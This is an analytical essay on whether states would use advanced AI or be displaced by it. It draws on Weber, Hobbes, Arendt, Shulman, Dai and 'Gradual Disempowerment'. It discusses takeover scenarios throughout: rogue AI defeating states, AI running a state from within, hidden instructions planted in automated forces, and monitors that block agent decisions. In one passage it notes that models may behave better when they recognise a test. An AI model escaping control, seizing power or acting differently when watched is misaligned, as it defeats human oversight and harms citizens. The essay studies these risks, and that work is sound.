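# Would States Use Advanced AI, or Would AI Replace Them?

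## States as artificial agents, and what replacing one would mean

A state is an organisation that governs a territory and its people and claims the sole right to use or license force there. States have been the strongest organisers of society for about three centuries. They tax, legislate, police, judge and go to war, and nearly every company, church and club works under rules that some state enforces. People do the work of states, but AI developers are now building systems that can do a growing share of it. These include AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps without a person approving each step. Some researchers expect this development to lead to superintelligence, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes as AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. What would happen to states if superintelligence arrived?

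One answer is that states would use advanced AI, as they have used railways, radio and nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues assume something like this. In their account, governments remain the main players, and rivals would sabotage a government that bid for sole dominance through AI. Another answer is that AI systems would replace states by defeating them, making them irrelevant or taking over their work from inside. A third view, between these two, is that agreements could bind states and AI systems, so that each keeps some power and accepts limits on it. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) comes close to this view. It proposes institutions in which people and AI agents hold different roles, and in which the AI systems of governments and those of private firms check one another.

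The word "replacement" can mislead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses "replacement doctrine" for the expectation that machines will take over people's jobs while separate sovereign states carry on much as before. That expectation is a version of the view that states use AI.

### What a state does

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the best-known definition of the state in *Politics as a Vocation*, a lecture to students at Munich in January 1919. Weber (1919) argued that states can be distinguished from other bodies only by their means, not by their purposes. In his definition, a state is a "human community" that succeeds in claiming, inside its own territory, "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force". The claim can succeed even though gangs use violence in every country. Because the monopoly is on legitimate force, the state can also delegate force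 to others, for example by permitting a private guard to carry a gun.

An AI system cannot be a state if "human community" is taken literally. But something that is not a state might still do a state's work, so a wider term is useful. An organising agent is a body that directs many people or machines, makes decisions as one, and sets rules that others must follow. A complete organising agent must collect resources, make decisions, enforce them and defend itself against rivals. A large corporation collects resources and makes decisions, but it relies on a state's courts and police to enforce its contracts and on a state's army to protect its property.

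Weber also explained that, to keep ruling, a ruler needs an obedient staff and control of material means such as money, offices and weapons. Pay and social honour secure the staff's obedience, and the fear of losing these rewards is, in his view, the final basis of their solidarity with the ruler. Weber sorted all states by who holds the material means. In some, the staff own them, as when a lord governs through nobles with their own power base and has to share his rule with them. In the modern bureaucratic state, officials own none of the equipment they work with. Monarchs built that kind of state by expropriating the people who had held administration, armies and finance in their own right.

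This part of Weber applies to AI better than his definition of the state does. If a ministry runs on models that a private company owns, hosts and can withdraw, it has given an outside party control over some of its means of administration, and it starts to resemble the lord who depended on his nobles. How much that matters depends on whether the government could take those means back, as the monarchs eventually did.

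### The artificial man

The comparison between states and machines is much older than computers. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes opened *Leviathan* (1651) with it. He asked why we shouldn't say that a watch, which moves itself by springs and wheels, has an artificial life. He then argued that human art can also make an artificial man, the state, "of greater stature and strength" than the natural one. In his analogy, sovereignty is the soul, which gives the whole body motion. Officials are the joints, and reward and punishment are the nerves that make each joint do its duty. The wealth of the members is the state's strength, counsellors are its memory, and civil war is its death. In Hobbes's account, people create the state by covenant, for their own protection.

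*The Handover* (Runciman, 2023) builds a theory of AI and politics on this picture. David Runciman, a professor of politics at Cambridge, argues that people have spent centuries making superhuman artificial agents in the form of states and corporations. He says a state is not literally a robot, because nobody can see or touch it. The historian of science George Dyson had read Hobbes as a forerunner of distributed artificial intelligence, with the state as a kind of enlarged brain. Runciman finds this reading attractive but rejects it, because Hobbes thought that groups tended to be stupider than their members and wanted a mechanism that would run even with a fool in charge. Runciman argues that a state can make more happen than a person can, and he calls this power "superagency", as distinct from superintelligence.

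Hobbes's list of the state's parts includes "an artificiall Reason and Will", which consists of equity and laws, so Runciman overstates a little when he writes that Hobbes nowhere gives the state an intelligence of its own. Still, people write the laws and do the counselling, so the state's reasoning comes from its human parts. The economist Glen Weyl takes the opposite view from Runciman in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025). He argues that corporations, democracies and religions already are superintelligences, because they have capabilities that no individual has alone.

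This disagreement affects whether AI could displace states. If a state's strength lies in action, a system that only thinks better does not yet threaten it. The system would also have to acquire money, staff or machines, and the means of force, and meanwhile the state could use such systems itself. If a state's strength lies in pooled intelligence, a machine that pools more of it competes with the state directly. Runciman's view seems more accurate for enforcement and defence. Weyl's fits tax administration or economic planning rather well, because much of that work is handling information.

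Neither view requires a conscious machine. Runciman uses an older sense of "person", from *persona*, a mask, in which a person is whatever others treat as acting, whether or not it can think for itself. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) similarly argues that some AI systems already function as actors in society, and that one can say so without granting them personhood or settling whether they have experiences.

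Runciman argues that modern states differ from Rome or the medieval Church in that people can copy them. He thinks there seems to be a blueprint that works regardless of the place and the population, and his examples are Denmark and South Korea, two very different countries that both prosper under it. This evidence is thin, because he picks two successes and many countries have adopted the same forms of government and stayed poor. Runciman concedes that copying is harder than it looks. A weaker version of his claim still holds, though, and it matters because software is far easier to copy than a civil service.

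Runciman calls the result of this copying the "First Singularity". Futurists use "the Singularity" for a coming moment when machines change what human life is, but Runciman argues that such a change has already happened once. Within about two centuries, economic growth took off after millennia of near-stagnation, and life expectancy more than doubled. He also lists the usual explanations, such as the scientific revolution, capitalism and luck, and claims only that modern states and corporations "facilitated" the change. States and corporations then built the computers. AI therefore arrives in a world that older artificial agents already dominate, and Runciman thinks their dealings with AI will decide people's fate. He expects states and corporations to fight over control of the machines. He also raises the possibility that states, corporations and AI systems will cooperate and leave people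 out, since all are inhuman and may have more in common with each other than with us.

### Where the likeness fails

If states are earlier machines of this sort, their history should hold lessons for AI, as Elsner argues in *The state as a model for AI control and alignment* (2024). Elsner holds that the best candidates for a practical superintelligence are systems of many agents, and that states are such systems because they join many unlike minds to reach goals beyond any one of them. Superintelligence would then have precedents, though writers on the subject tend to treat it as unprecedented and try to predict its behaviour from first principles. Two standard worries about AI also apply to states. One is the principal-agent problem, in which a delegate pursues its own aims. The other is instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to lead to the same intermediate aims,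 such as more resources and continued existence. Political thinkers have long dealt with both problems in states, and Elsner draws on two of their remedies, checks and balances and rulers' need for legitimacy.

Other work makes the premise about many agents plausible. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes "group agents", such as fully automated corporations, whose beliefs and aims might differ from those of every AI system inside them. Someone might design such a group, or it might emerge unplanned from a market in AI services. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) proposes an "AI Leviathan", a group of cooperating AI systems that give up some of their power in exchange for protection and order, and band together against defectors. The paper also warns of collusion, concentrated power and failure of the whole system at once. Hobbes's covenant protects the people who make it, but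 if machines make the covenant, people's safety depends on what those machines are for.

The people who make up a state can refuse its orders. They can resign, emigrate, work slowly or join the rebels, and much of what keeps governments tolerable depends on their ability to do so. The classic statement of this point is by the political theorist Hannah Arendt, whose *Reflections on Violence* (1969) separates power, which comes from people acting together and needs numbers, from violence, which comes from implements and can to some extent do without numbers. Arendt observes that governments have always had overwhelmingly better weapons than their subjects, but revolutions still succeed because this advantage lasts only as long as soldiers and police obey. In the Hungarian Revolution, the weapons changed hands within hours in some cases. When students and strikers shook France in 1968, President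 de Gaulle travelled to see his generals in person and won their support with concessions, which Arendt takes as a sign that he could not simply command it.

She allowed that one development, robot soldiers, could overturn this order by removing the human factor and perhaps letting one man with a push-button destroy whomever he pleased. Berkowitz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Total Domination*, connects the remark with AI and drone warfare and with the regimes that would gain most from them. The same reasoning extends to clerks and tax inspectors. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* points out that institutions today can delegate only to people, whose goals often differ from those of whoever delegates. With artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across intellectual work, machines could do every task an institution needs to survive. *Liberty by Design* draws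 the political conclusion that an automated institution might answer to its leaders alone, whereas an institution now fails if its people walk out. Elsner also warns that computing could destabilise the international order by reducing the number of people who take part in a state's decisions.

Refusal is a limited safeguard. Arendt notes that impotent regimes have lasted for long periods because nobody tested them, and that Gandhi's methods would have ended in massacre against Stalin or Hitler. AI systems might also refuse orders if their goals differ from their operators', but they would be acting on those goals, so citizens could not count on them to refuse. Staffing a state with AI would therefore remove the check that people now provide if the systems obeyed, and put a different power in its place if they did not.

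### Replacement from outside, replacement from within, and rule by a few

According to *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), the autonomous power of AI "either rewires or, in certain cases, bypasses the state altogether", except as a customer. Rewiring and bypassing correspond roughly to two ways a state could be replaced.

Replacement from outside means that AI systems, acting as a rival power, defeat or bypass the state. The version familiar from films is a war with a rogue AI, a system that acts against the wishes of its developers and the authorities and that they cannot readily stop. Replacement could also happen without a war. Automated firms could trade mostly with one another, hold their assets where no government can reach them, and settle their disputes under their own rules, until the state governed only what the firms had no use for.

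A state replaced from within keeps its name, flag and laws, but AI systems do its work and in effect make its decisions. Ministers sign what the systems draft because they have no independent way to judge it. Arendt had already raised this worry about offices staffed by people. She called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody" and thought it the most tyrannical form of rule, because no one in it can answer for what the whole system does. If AI systems filled the offices, almost no people would be left in them.

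Rule by an AI company, or by any small group that commands the AI, is a different outcome because people, though very few, remain in charge. The English East India Company is a precedent for a company that taxes a territory and keeps its own forces. A faction that used AI to seize an existing government would leave the state in place and change its rulers. Whether the AI obeys is a separate question from whether the people who command it deserve obedience. According to *Liberty by Design*, nobody yet knows whether AI systems will be aligned with human wishes, but history has already shown that many leaders are not.

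The forum post *AI Researchers Don’t Understand the State* objects to the company version. It argues that many people in the field treat AI companies as the main actors and governments as background. Yet a company that "wins" would have to stop everyone else on Earth from building dangerous AI, which amounts to gaining control of every government. Why would governments allow that? Any story of corporate takeover should answer this question, but the objection doesn't rule out the case in which a company's leaders and a government's leaders are on the same side.

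### What an observer could check

Terms such as "control" and "sovereignty" are too vague to distinguish these outcomes. Weber's list of what rulers need suggests more concrete questions: who can tax, who can switch off whom, and whose orders the armed forces follow.

| Outcome | Who can tax | Who can switch off whom | Whose orders armed forces follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| States use AI | Governments, including the income of AI firms and AI agents | Officials can shut down an AI system and go on governing | Those of the lawful government |
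| Replacement from outside | AI systems gather resources that no government can reach | Governments cannot stop the AI systems, which may be able to disable governments | State forces lose, or no longer matter; AI systems direct forces of their own |
| Replacement from within | Governments in name; AI systems assess, collect and spend | Officials have the legal right, but the state would stop working if they used it | Officials' in form; AI systems select the orders or carry them out |
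| Rule by a company or small group | The group, directly or through a captured government | The group alone holds the switch | Those of the group |
| Binding agreements | Each side, within agreed shares | Neither side alone, or only on agreed grounds | Those of governments, within agreed limits |

Each of these markers can mislead. An AI agent that steals money has not taxed anyone, because a tax is a regular claim that people generally accept and pay. Similarly, Arendt's robber with a knife gets perfect obedience without governing anybody. An off switch can make a state look more in control than it is, because a legal right to shut a system down is of little use if pensions, payrolls and air defence would stop the same afternoon. A government that had run for a month without its main AI supplier would have given better evidence of control than any contract clause could.

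The obedience of the armed forces is the hardest to predict. Arendt observed that the collapse of a government's power often shows only in direct confrontation, and until then an army that would refuse orders looks the same as one that would obey. Replacement by AI from within would be similarly hard to detect, because a state that uses AI and a state run by AI will have similar records as long as the systems recommend what officials would have chosen anyway. Disputes can reveal the difference, when officials want one thing, the systems recommend or do another, and somebody can see which happens.

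## Why AI systems might outcompete organisations made of people

The case for expecting AI systems to displace states starts from what each of them runs on. An organisation's substrate is whatever does its thinking and acting, which means people in a state and computers in an AI system. People learn slowly, tire, forget, misunderstand one another and want different things, and much of the machinery of government exists to cope with these facts. An organisation of AI systems might not have to. Different writers have supplied different parts of the argument, which fit together roughly like this:

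1. How much an organisation can do depends heavily on how quickly, cheaply and faithfully its members think, communicate and act.
2. AI systems will become able to do nearly all the work for which organisations now need people, including management and, through machines, physical work.
3. Developers can copy AI workers, speed them up, run them without rest and give them identical knowledge and goals. Nobody can do this with people, except slowly and imperfectly.
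4. So an organisation of AI systems would get more done with the same resources than an organisation of people, and would hold together at a larger size.
5. Organisations that get more done and hold together better tend to displace others, by trade or by war, unless something protects the others.
6. States are organisations of people.

Conclusion: unless something protects them, states will tend to lose to organisations of AI systems.

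The argument works even if AI systems are no smarter than the most capable people, since a competent AI worker would be enough if its owner could copy it a million times. The systems also don't need to be hostile to states, just as a firm doesn't need to hate its rivals to undercut them. But premise 2 is a forecast, and anyone who doubts it need not accept the conclusion.

### Five advantages of software workers

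Copying is probably the most important of the claimed advantages. A state needs about two decades to raise and train a tax inspector, and each additional inspector takes just as long. An AI developer pays for training once and can then run as many copies of the model as its computers can hold. *AGIs as collectives* (2020) argues that a developer who had trained only one AGI would still have strong incentives to copy it many times and let the copies share what they learned. The essay compares such a collective with humanity, which overtook chimpanzees because millions of people built up a culture together, not because any one person was clever enough.

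But copying only moves the shortage from workers to hardware, because every running copy occupies chips and uses electricity. In a stock-market filing, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, valued its own use of Claude at the prices it charges customers. This value first exceeded its monthly staff costs, excluding payment in shares, in April 2026. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the value kept climbing, and by September it was more than 250 times its January level. Customer prices probably overstate what the usage costs Anthropic, but running a large AI workforce clearly still costs money.

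Computers can also run a model faster than a person thinks, but an organisation's slowest necessary steps limit how much it speeds up. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. When p is 90%, even infinitely fast machines make the whole only ten times faster, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before.

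Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's staff in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* and concluded that human attention had become the bottleneck for what agents produce. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. On that figure, even infinitely fast agents would have shortened the sessions by only a fifth. This waiting may do the company little harm, since an idle agent costs little and its user can attend to other agents meanwhile. But the organisations that gain most from speed will be those that let agents continue without asking anyone, and a government would have good reason not to allow that for arrests or air strikes.

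AI's ability to work without rest matters less. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so a worker that never stops could do roughly four times as much at the same speed. Hospitals and armies already get round-the-clock work from people by running shifts, though this requires more staff and handovers lead to some mistakes.

Exact sharing of knowledge is a bigger advantage, but it applies mainly when a model is copied. When an experienced official retires, much of what she knows leaves with her, whereas every copy of a trained model starts with everything the original had learned. What a copy learns later on the job is usually stored in notes and records outside the model, which another copy has to find and read, much as a human colleague would. Developers can train a new version on the accumulated experience and replace every copy with it at once, but training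 takes time and can damage other skills.

The remaining claim is that copies have the same goal. Besides the pay and honour that Weber described, states spend heavily on auditors, inspectors and courts, because their employees have interests of their own. Copies with a common goal might need much less of this. But copies with identical goals can still be rivals, as two misers are when each wants money for himself. Copies will cooperate fully only if their goal concerns something beyond the individual copy, such as the group's success or one person's wishes. Each would then give way to another that could serve the goal better.

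### Workers that accept deletion

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, asks what would happen if competition favoured groups of this kind. The paper is about brain emulations, software models that reproduce the behaviour of a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's job. Shulman defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations, each willing to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims. By sacrifice he mostly means deletion, and he argues that workers who accept it would be far more productive than workers who resist.

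Human output varies a great deal with tiredness, distraction and boredom. An employer of emulations could save a worker's state at its most productive moment, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman estimates that this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. For longer jobs, the employer could make copies from a state saved after the worker had learned the background. To improve training, the employer could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, use the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest to free their computers. An emulation that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape this treatment.

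Copying would also produce trustworthy staff. An employer could test copies of one saved state exhaustively, including with staged temptations, and inspect their software. Any later copy of that state would start with the loyalties the tests had found. Experience might eventually change a copy's values, so the members of a superorganism would agree to be deleted before that could happen.

Shulman suggests that some people might agree to such a life because of views they already hold. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that psychological connection and continuity matter and personal identity does not. Someone who agrees might regard being deleted and replaced by a copy made the night before as no worse than forgetting an evening. In a survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and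 builds an identical one elsewhere. A soldier who would die once for her country might also do it many times if other copies could carry on her life.

Only a few such people would have to exist at first, because Shulman expects market competition to make their copies common. Owners would keep making copies until wages fell to the cost of renting the hardware that a copy runs on. Margins would then be so thin that a lineage with even a modest advantage could outbid the others for computers, and emulations that insisted on surviving could no longer afford the hardware. A government could forbid the practice, but its economy would then grow more slowly than those of countries that allowed it. In the economies Shulman considers, which double in size within weeks, a small difference in growth would soon become a large difference in military power.

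He also thinks superorganisms would be harder to deter. He imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first destroys the other completely but loses 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Ordinary individuals would each face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism would treat the loss as routine and replace its members on new hardware, which Shulman says it could build from the spoils of war. But a completely destroyed enemy would probably leave no spoils, and retaliation that killed 90% of the attacker's inhabitants would probably also destroy its chip factories and power stations.

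Shulman calls the paper a very brief sketch, and it contains no data on emulations because none exist. Its predictions are strongest under nearly perfect competition and very fast growth, and weaken if hardware is scarce or a few owners control it. Unlike with emulations, developers can constantly start and stop copies of today's AI models without first finding a person who accepts being treated this way. But trust may be harder to establish with AI models. An emulation would have the motives of a known person, whereas a developer has to infer a model's motives from its behaviour, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards.

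### Size without conflicts of interest

Shulman's argument concerns the individual worker. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019), a short forum post, considers how large an organisation could grow if its workers had no conflicts of interest. Large companies can spread fixed costs over more sales, and their products may become more useful as more people use them. Monopolies that merge can also supply each other at cost instead of each adding a mark-up. Companies nevertheless stop growing at some size, which Dai attributes to coordination costs that rise faster than the number of people. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to reach an agreement, and a hundred people form 4,950. Managers and departments exist partly to avoid most of these negotiations, but they create new rivalries.

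Dai imagines a company in which every worker is an AGI that tries to do what the chief executive wants. Such workers would not hide bad news to win promotion, exaggerate their budgets or need supervisors to check that they were working. He argues that almost all internal coordination costs would disappear, because they come from differences in values, and that such companies could therefore grow much bigger. Considering efficiency alone, he sees no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the whole economy. The copies would only have to be reliably loyal to the same person, whereas his earlier suggestion that different AGIs might merge their goals into one required them to have explicit mathematical goals.

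To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a government has a million front-line staff and every manager has ten subordinates. An order from the top passes through six layers, since 10^6 is a million. If each layer preserves 95% of the order's intent, about 74% reaches the front line (0.95^6). If each layer preserves 99.9%, more than 99% does. Small losses compound across layers, so a workforce as large as a state's could be much easier to direct if each layer passed on orders slightly more accurately.

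The calculation assumes that intent can be measured in percentages and that nobody checks or repairs the order on its way down. It also doesn't distinguish disobedience from error. Loyal copies wouldn't disobey, but they could still misunderstand. The Decoder reported that, in Anthropic's analysis of Claude's use in November 2025, requests from software developers' programs succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks that would have taken a person under an hour, and about 45% of the time on tasks that would have taken more than five hours. Six steps in a row at 60%, with no correction, would leave less than 5%. Newer models do better, and completing a task is not the same as passing on an order, but 99.9% at every layer is a demanding standard that AI systems may not meet.

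A chain of command that transmits more than 99% of an order also has a drawback, because it transmits bad orders just as faithfully. Human subordinates sometimes rescue a foolish policy by quietly adapting it to local conditions, or by delaying it until the minister changes her mind.

Dai's argument also leaves an information problem unsolved. Soviet planners failed partly because factory managers lied to them, and partly because no central office could know what every factory and shop needed. Loyal AGIs would solve the first problem, but copies in different places would still have to report what they had seen, and something at the centre would have to process those reports and act on them. AGIs might be much better at this than a planning ministry, but shared goals alone would not solve the second problem.

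### Shared faults and physical needs

The uniformity that makes copies easy to direct also makes them likely to fail together. Suppose ten guards protect a weapons store and an attacker has a 10% chance of corrupting each one. If the guards fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion (0.1^10). If they are identical copies, and whatever corrupts one corrupts them all, the chance is 10%.

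Human guards are never fully independent, since they may all hate the same ruler or go unpaid in the same month. If there is a 1% chance of an event that turns every guard at once, the chance of total failure is at least 1%, which is a hundred million times the figure for independent guards. AI copies are not perfectly identical in practice either, because each has different instructions and has read different material. But an attacker who obtains a copy can rehearse against it in private until a trick works and then try the same trick on all the others, which is not possible with human guards.

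Identical guards are safer than independent ones when a single failure is enough to cause harm. If ten guards are keeping a secret and each has a 10% chance of leaking it, the secret will get out about 65% of the time if they are independent (1 − 0.9^10), but only 10% of the time if they are identical. A state that replaced its officials with copies might suffer fewer leaks and less petty corruption, but run a greater risk that all of them would fail or change sides at once. Most states seem likely to be worse off as a result, because they rarely survive losing their entire army but often survive leaks.

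The remedies give up some of the advantages of using copies. A government could mix models from several developers, but these would share knowledge less exactly and might have different goals. They may also have the same weaknesses if they were trained on similar data by similar methods. Restoring each copy to a saved state, as Shulman proposes, prevents its values from drifting but also restores any fault that an attacker has already found.

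AI systems also need chips, electricity, cooling, repairs and land for data centres, which software can't supply for itself. States today govern the land and can cut off the power. Premise 4 compares organisations that have the same resources, but an organisation of AI systems would start with almost none of its own and would have to buy, borrow or steal them. Until machines can also mine, build and repair on a large scale, it would have to employ people for that work, and to that extent it would be made of people, like the organisations it was trying to outcompete.

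### AI workforces in 2026

Much of the public evidence on large AI workforces comes from Anthropic. In September 2026, it reported that about 30,000 research and engineering agents were working at the same time on one of its internal platforms. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development by August and had some part in more than 90% of it. But Anthropic said Claude did not yet work fully autonomously on any of the research and development tasks the company had examined, according to *אנתרופיק מציגה* in the Israeli business daily Globes.

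The 30,000 agents are about 3% as many as the million staff in the chain-of-command illustration, and they are not quite equivalent to 30,000 employees. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August the agents under employees' direct control were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, and Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* gives a ratio of 19 to one for the company's research organisations. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, the researchers assumed a 40-hour week for each person and added up the agents' running time, including that of any helper agents but leaving out waits of more than 30 minutes. This measures hours of activity, so six times the hours does not mean six times the work or the value.

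Between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Financial Express, the number of code changes per engineer rose about 5.1 times and the number of contracts per legal employee 3.1 times. Deals per salesperson rose 1.7 times, and hires per recruiter only 1.4 times. The gains seem to shrink where the work depends on persuading somebody outside the company. Much of a state's work is of this kind, including negotiating with other governments, hearing witnesses and getting citizens to comply. States also process many forms and contracts, where the larger gains might apply.

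Infobae reports that automatic monitors at Anthropic examined more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000 in total. A separate system that reviews some of the records afterwards flagged one or two cases in every thousand. An agent can make a bad decision that no monitor would forbid, and monitors can miss things, so the lower rate doesn't show that the agents are 99.998% reliable.

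Another measure is the length of task that a model can handle. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cited a finding by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, that the model Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR could measure. METR usually measures the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. That rate is impressive for a machine doing two days' work. It would be too low for jobs where failure is dangerous, such as air traffic control, but an organisation that can easily check the results can have the model try again.

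In November, METR published the closest thing to an outside check on Anthropic's figures, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which it reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that people remained in control and used the models largely as research assistants, but it saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's summary of the finding, that AI "can't yet make the most important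 contributions to model training on its own".

Other researchers can't fully check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. But one comparison in the published part bears on the substrate argument. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, while the company's models improved only about twice as fast as before. The two figures cover different periods, and people may overrate their own productivity. Still, we should expect a gap like this from Amdahl's law, because a large gain for each worker becomes a smaller gain for the organisation when some steps don't speed up. This weakens the inference from better workers to a better organisation, at least while people still have to do some of the steps.

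### A state can run on computers too

The premise that states are organisations of people is true today but need not remain true. A government can put AI systems into its ministries, police and army while keeping its territory, laws and taxes. It would then have AI's advantages of copying, speed and uniform loyalty, on top of the resources it already holds.

Shulman and Dai both expect governments to do this. Shulman describes a state that copies saved emulations billions of times to staff its army, bureaucracy and police, and replaces each copy after a short period of work. There could be one such official for every resident. He also imagines two mistrustful nation-states, each with a government made up entirely of copies from a different superorganism. Dai thinks some countries may nationalise all their productive resources and place them under one AGI, perhaps loyal to a supreme leader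 or a small group, and so outcompete countries unwilling to follow. In both accounts, the state becomes a hybrid with a government's powers and a largely artificial workforce, rather than losing to a rival of another kind.

This changes the conclusion of the substrate argument. If the premises about AI workers are correct, organisations that rely on people alone will tend to lose to organisations that use AI, but the winners may well be states. Whether a state or an AI system wins then matters less than who directs the hybrid of the two. Shulman observes that the same uniform staff could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or create a permanent totalitarianism. An efficient bureaucracy would serve elected ministers, a dictator, the company that supplied the models or the models' own aims equally well, and in each case it might need very little from its citizens.

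A government would also have to adopt AI quickly enough to keep up with its rivals, and the systems would have to do what officials wanted. Dai's post assumes the systems are loyal to a chosen person from the start, but officials would have to establish that loyalty by checking the systems' work. The experience of Anthropic's staff suggests how hard this could become. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, cites an estimate by Wilmers and colleagues of how long people would need just to read what their agents write. A week's output would take 12 hours to read in marketing and communications, 43 hours in finance and accounting, and 424 hours in engineering and research, which is about two and a half times the number of hours in a week.

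Staff have responded by spending more of their time managing agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the share of interactive sessions devoted to this work rose from 10% to 22%. One engineer quoted by Hochstein complained that agents ask for help with trivial problems as urgently as with emergencies. Employees have therefore begun using agents to sort other agents' requests or review their output. This takes less of their attention, but it leaves them relying on one agent's account of what the others have done.

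Anthropic has described a future in which people still set the direction while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, The Decoder reported. At those ratios, between 1,000 and 10,000 people could direct a state that now needs a million staff. They would be few enough to form a faction, and each would be responsible for work that once took 100 to 1,000 people, without time to read most of it. A rival government that didn't review the work would act sooner, so even officials who wanted to stay in charge would have a reason to read less.

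## How AI could replace a state from within

Officials may lose control of a state if they can't read everything their AI systems write, but its citizens could lose control sooner, while the officials are still firmly in charge. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states have served their citizens fairly well mostly because they needed them. Citizens pay taxes, run the economy, staff the offices and fill the army, and a government that treats them too badly gets less of all this. If AI took over these contributions one after another, a government would lose less and less by neglecting its citizens. The argument doesn't require a coup, a sudden jump in capabilities or an AI system that seeks power.

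### Votes and refusals

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people control a state. Explicit control comes from actions meant to steer the state, such as voting or suing the government. Implicit control comes from the state's dependence on people who might not cooperate, such as the soldiers in Arendt's account who won't fire on a crowd. The paper suggests that implicit control may matter more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a state without it.

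When somebody powerful defies explicit control, it seems to depend on implicit control. Suppose a president loses an election and won't leave. The vote removes him only if clerks certify it, guards admit the winner and generals take the winner's orders. To stay, he needs many of these people to plan in secret and break the law together. A plot that needs 100 people, each with an independent 5% chance of reporting it, stays secret about 0.6% of the time (0.95^100). If it needs only five people and an automated force, it stays secret about 77% of the time (0.95^5). Real plotters do better than this because they recruit their friends, but needing fewer people would still help them a great deal.

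The robot soldiers Arendt described would free a ruler from needing accomplices, but he might lose control of them. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), insiders could plant hidden instructions in an automated force, and foreign hackers could take it over.

Implicit control also depends on explicit control. A general who is willing to disobey needs some idea of whom the other generals will obey, and they can all learn this at the same time from an election result or a court ruling. Elections would therefore still be useful in a state with some human soldiers left, but there would be much less to coordinate in a state with none.

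### What the state would stop needing

The loss of tax revenue from workers would probably affect policy well before human work became worthless. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The intelligence curse*, argue that governments build schools, courts and roads partly because productive citizens pay the cost back in taxes. Suppose, using invented numbers and ignoring interest, that educating a child costs the government $150,000 and raises the child's lifetime earnings by $600,000, of which taxes take 30%. The government gets back $180,000, which is more than it spent. If competition from AI cuts the gain in earnings to $400,000, the government gets back only $120,000. The education is still worth far more than it costs, but the treasury loses $30,000. A government that earned most of its income from AI companies could maximise revenue by spending the money on power stations instead.

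Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to value AI systems in administration partly because systems that stay under control don't build up power bases or object to policies on grounds of conscience. In policing, AI could help governments predict unrest and stop it before it creates pressure. Governments now have to avoid antagonising the part of the population that supplies their police and soldiers, and automated forces would also remove this constraint.

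AI could also change the law. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. As statutes grew longer and more complex, citizens would need AI systems to find out what rights they had, and courts might need their own to decide whether the citizens' systems were correct.

Life in such a state might be pleasant for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, "relative disempowerment", in which crime and petty corruption fall and public services improve, but citizens can no longer influence what the government does. In the worse outcome, "absolute disempowerment", the state treats people as a nuisance or a threat, and they struggle to keep basic freedoms. The first could lead to the second, because people who had already lost their influence would have no way to stop the change.

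### Why a government might not stop

A government could foresee all this and go ahead anyway. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that keep people in charge of defence, regulation and economic planning to fall behind countries that hand these tasks to AI. *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), by MacInnes and colleagues, presents a theoretical model of this kind of pressure, summarised in *The Intelligence Curse*. In this model, each possible form of society has a level of welfare and a level of competitiveness, and only those competitive enough to survive conflict with the others remain available.

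In this model, a useful technology can make people worse off. To use invented scores, suppose the existing form of society scores 8 for welfare and 10 for competitiveness, and a state survives only if its competitiveness is within 3 points of the most competitive form. A new technology makes two more forms possible. One scores 10 for welfare and 9 for competitiveness, and the other scores 3 for welfare and 15 for competitiveness. States now need at least 12 for competitiveness to survive, so only the last form is left and welfare falls from 8 to 3.

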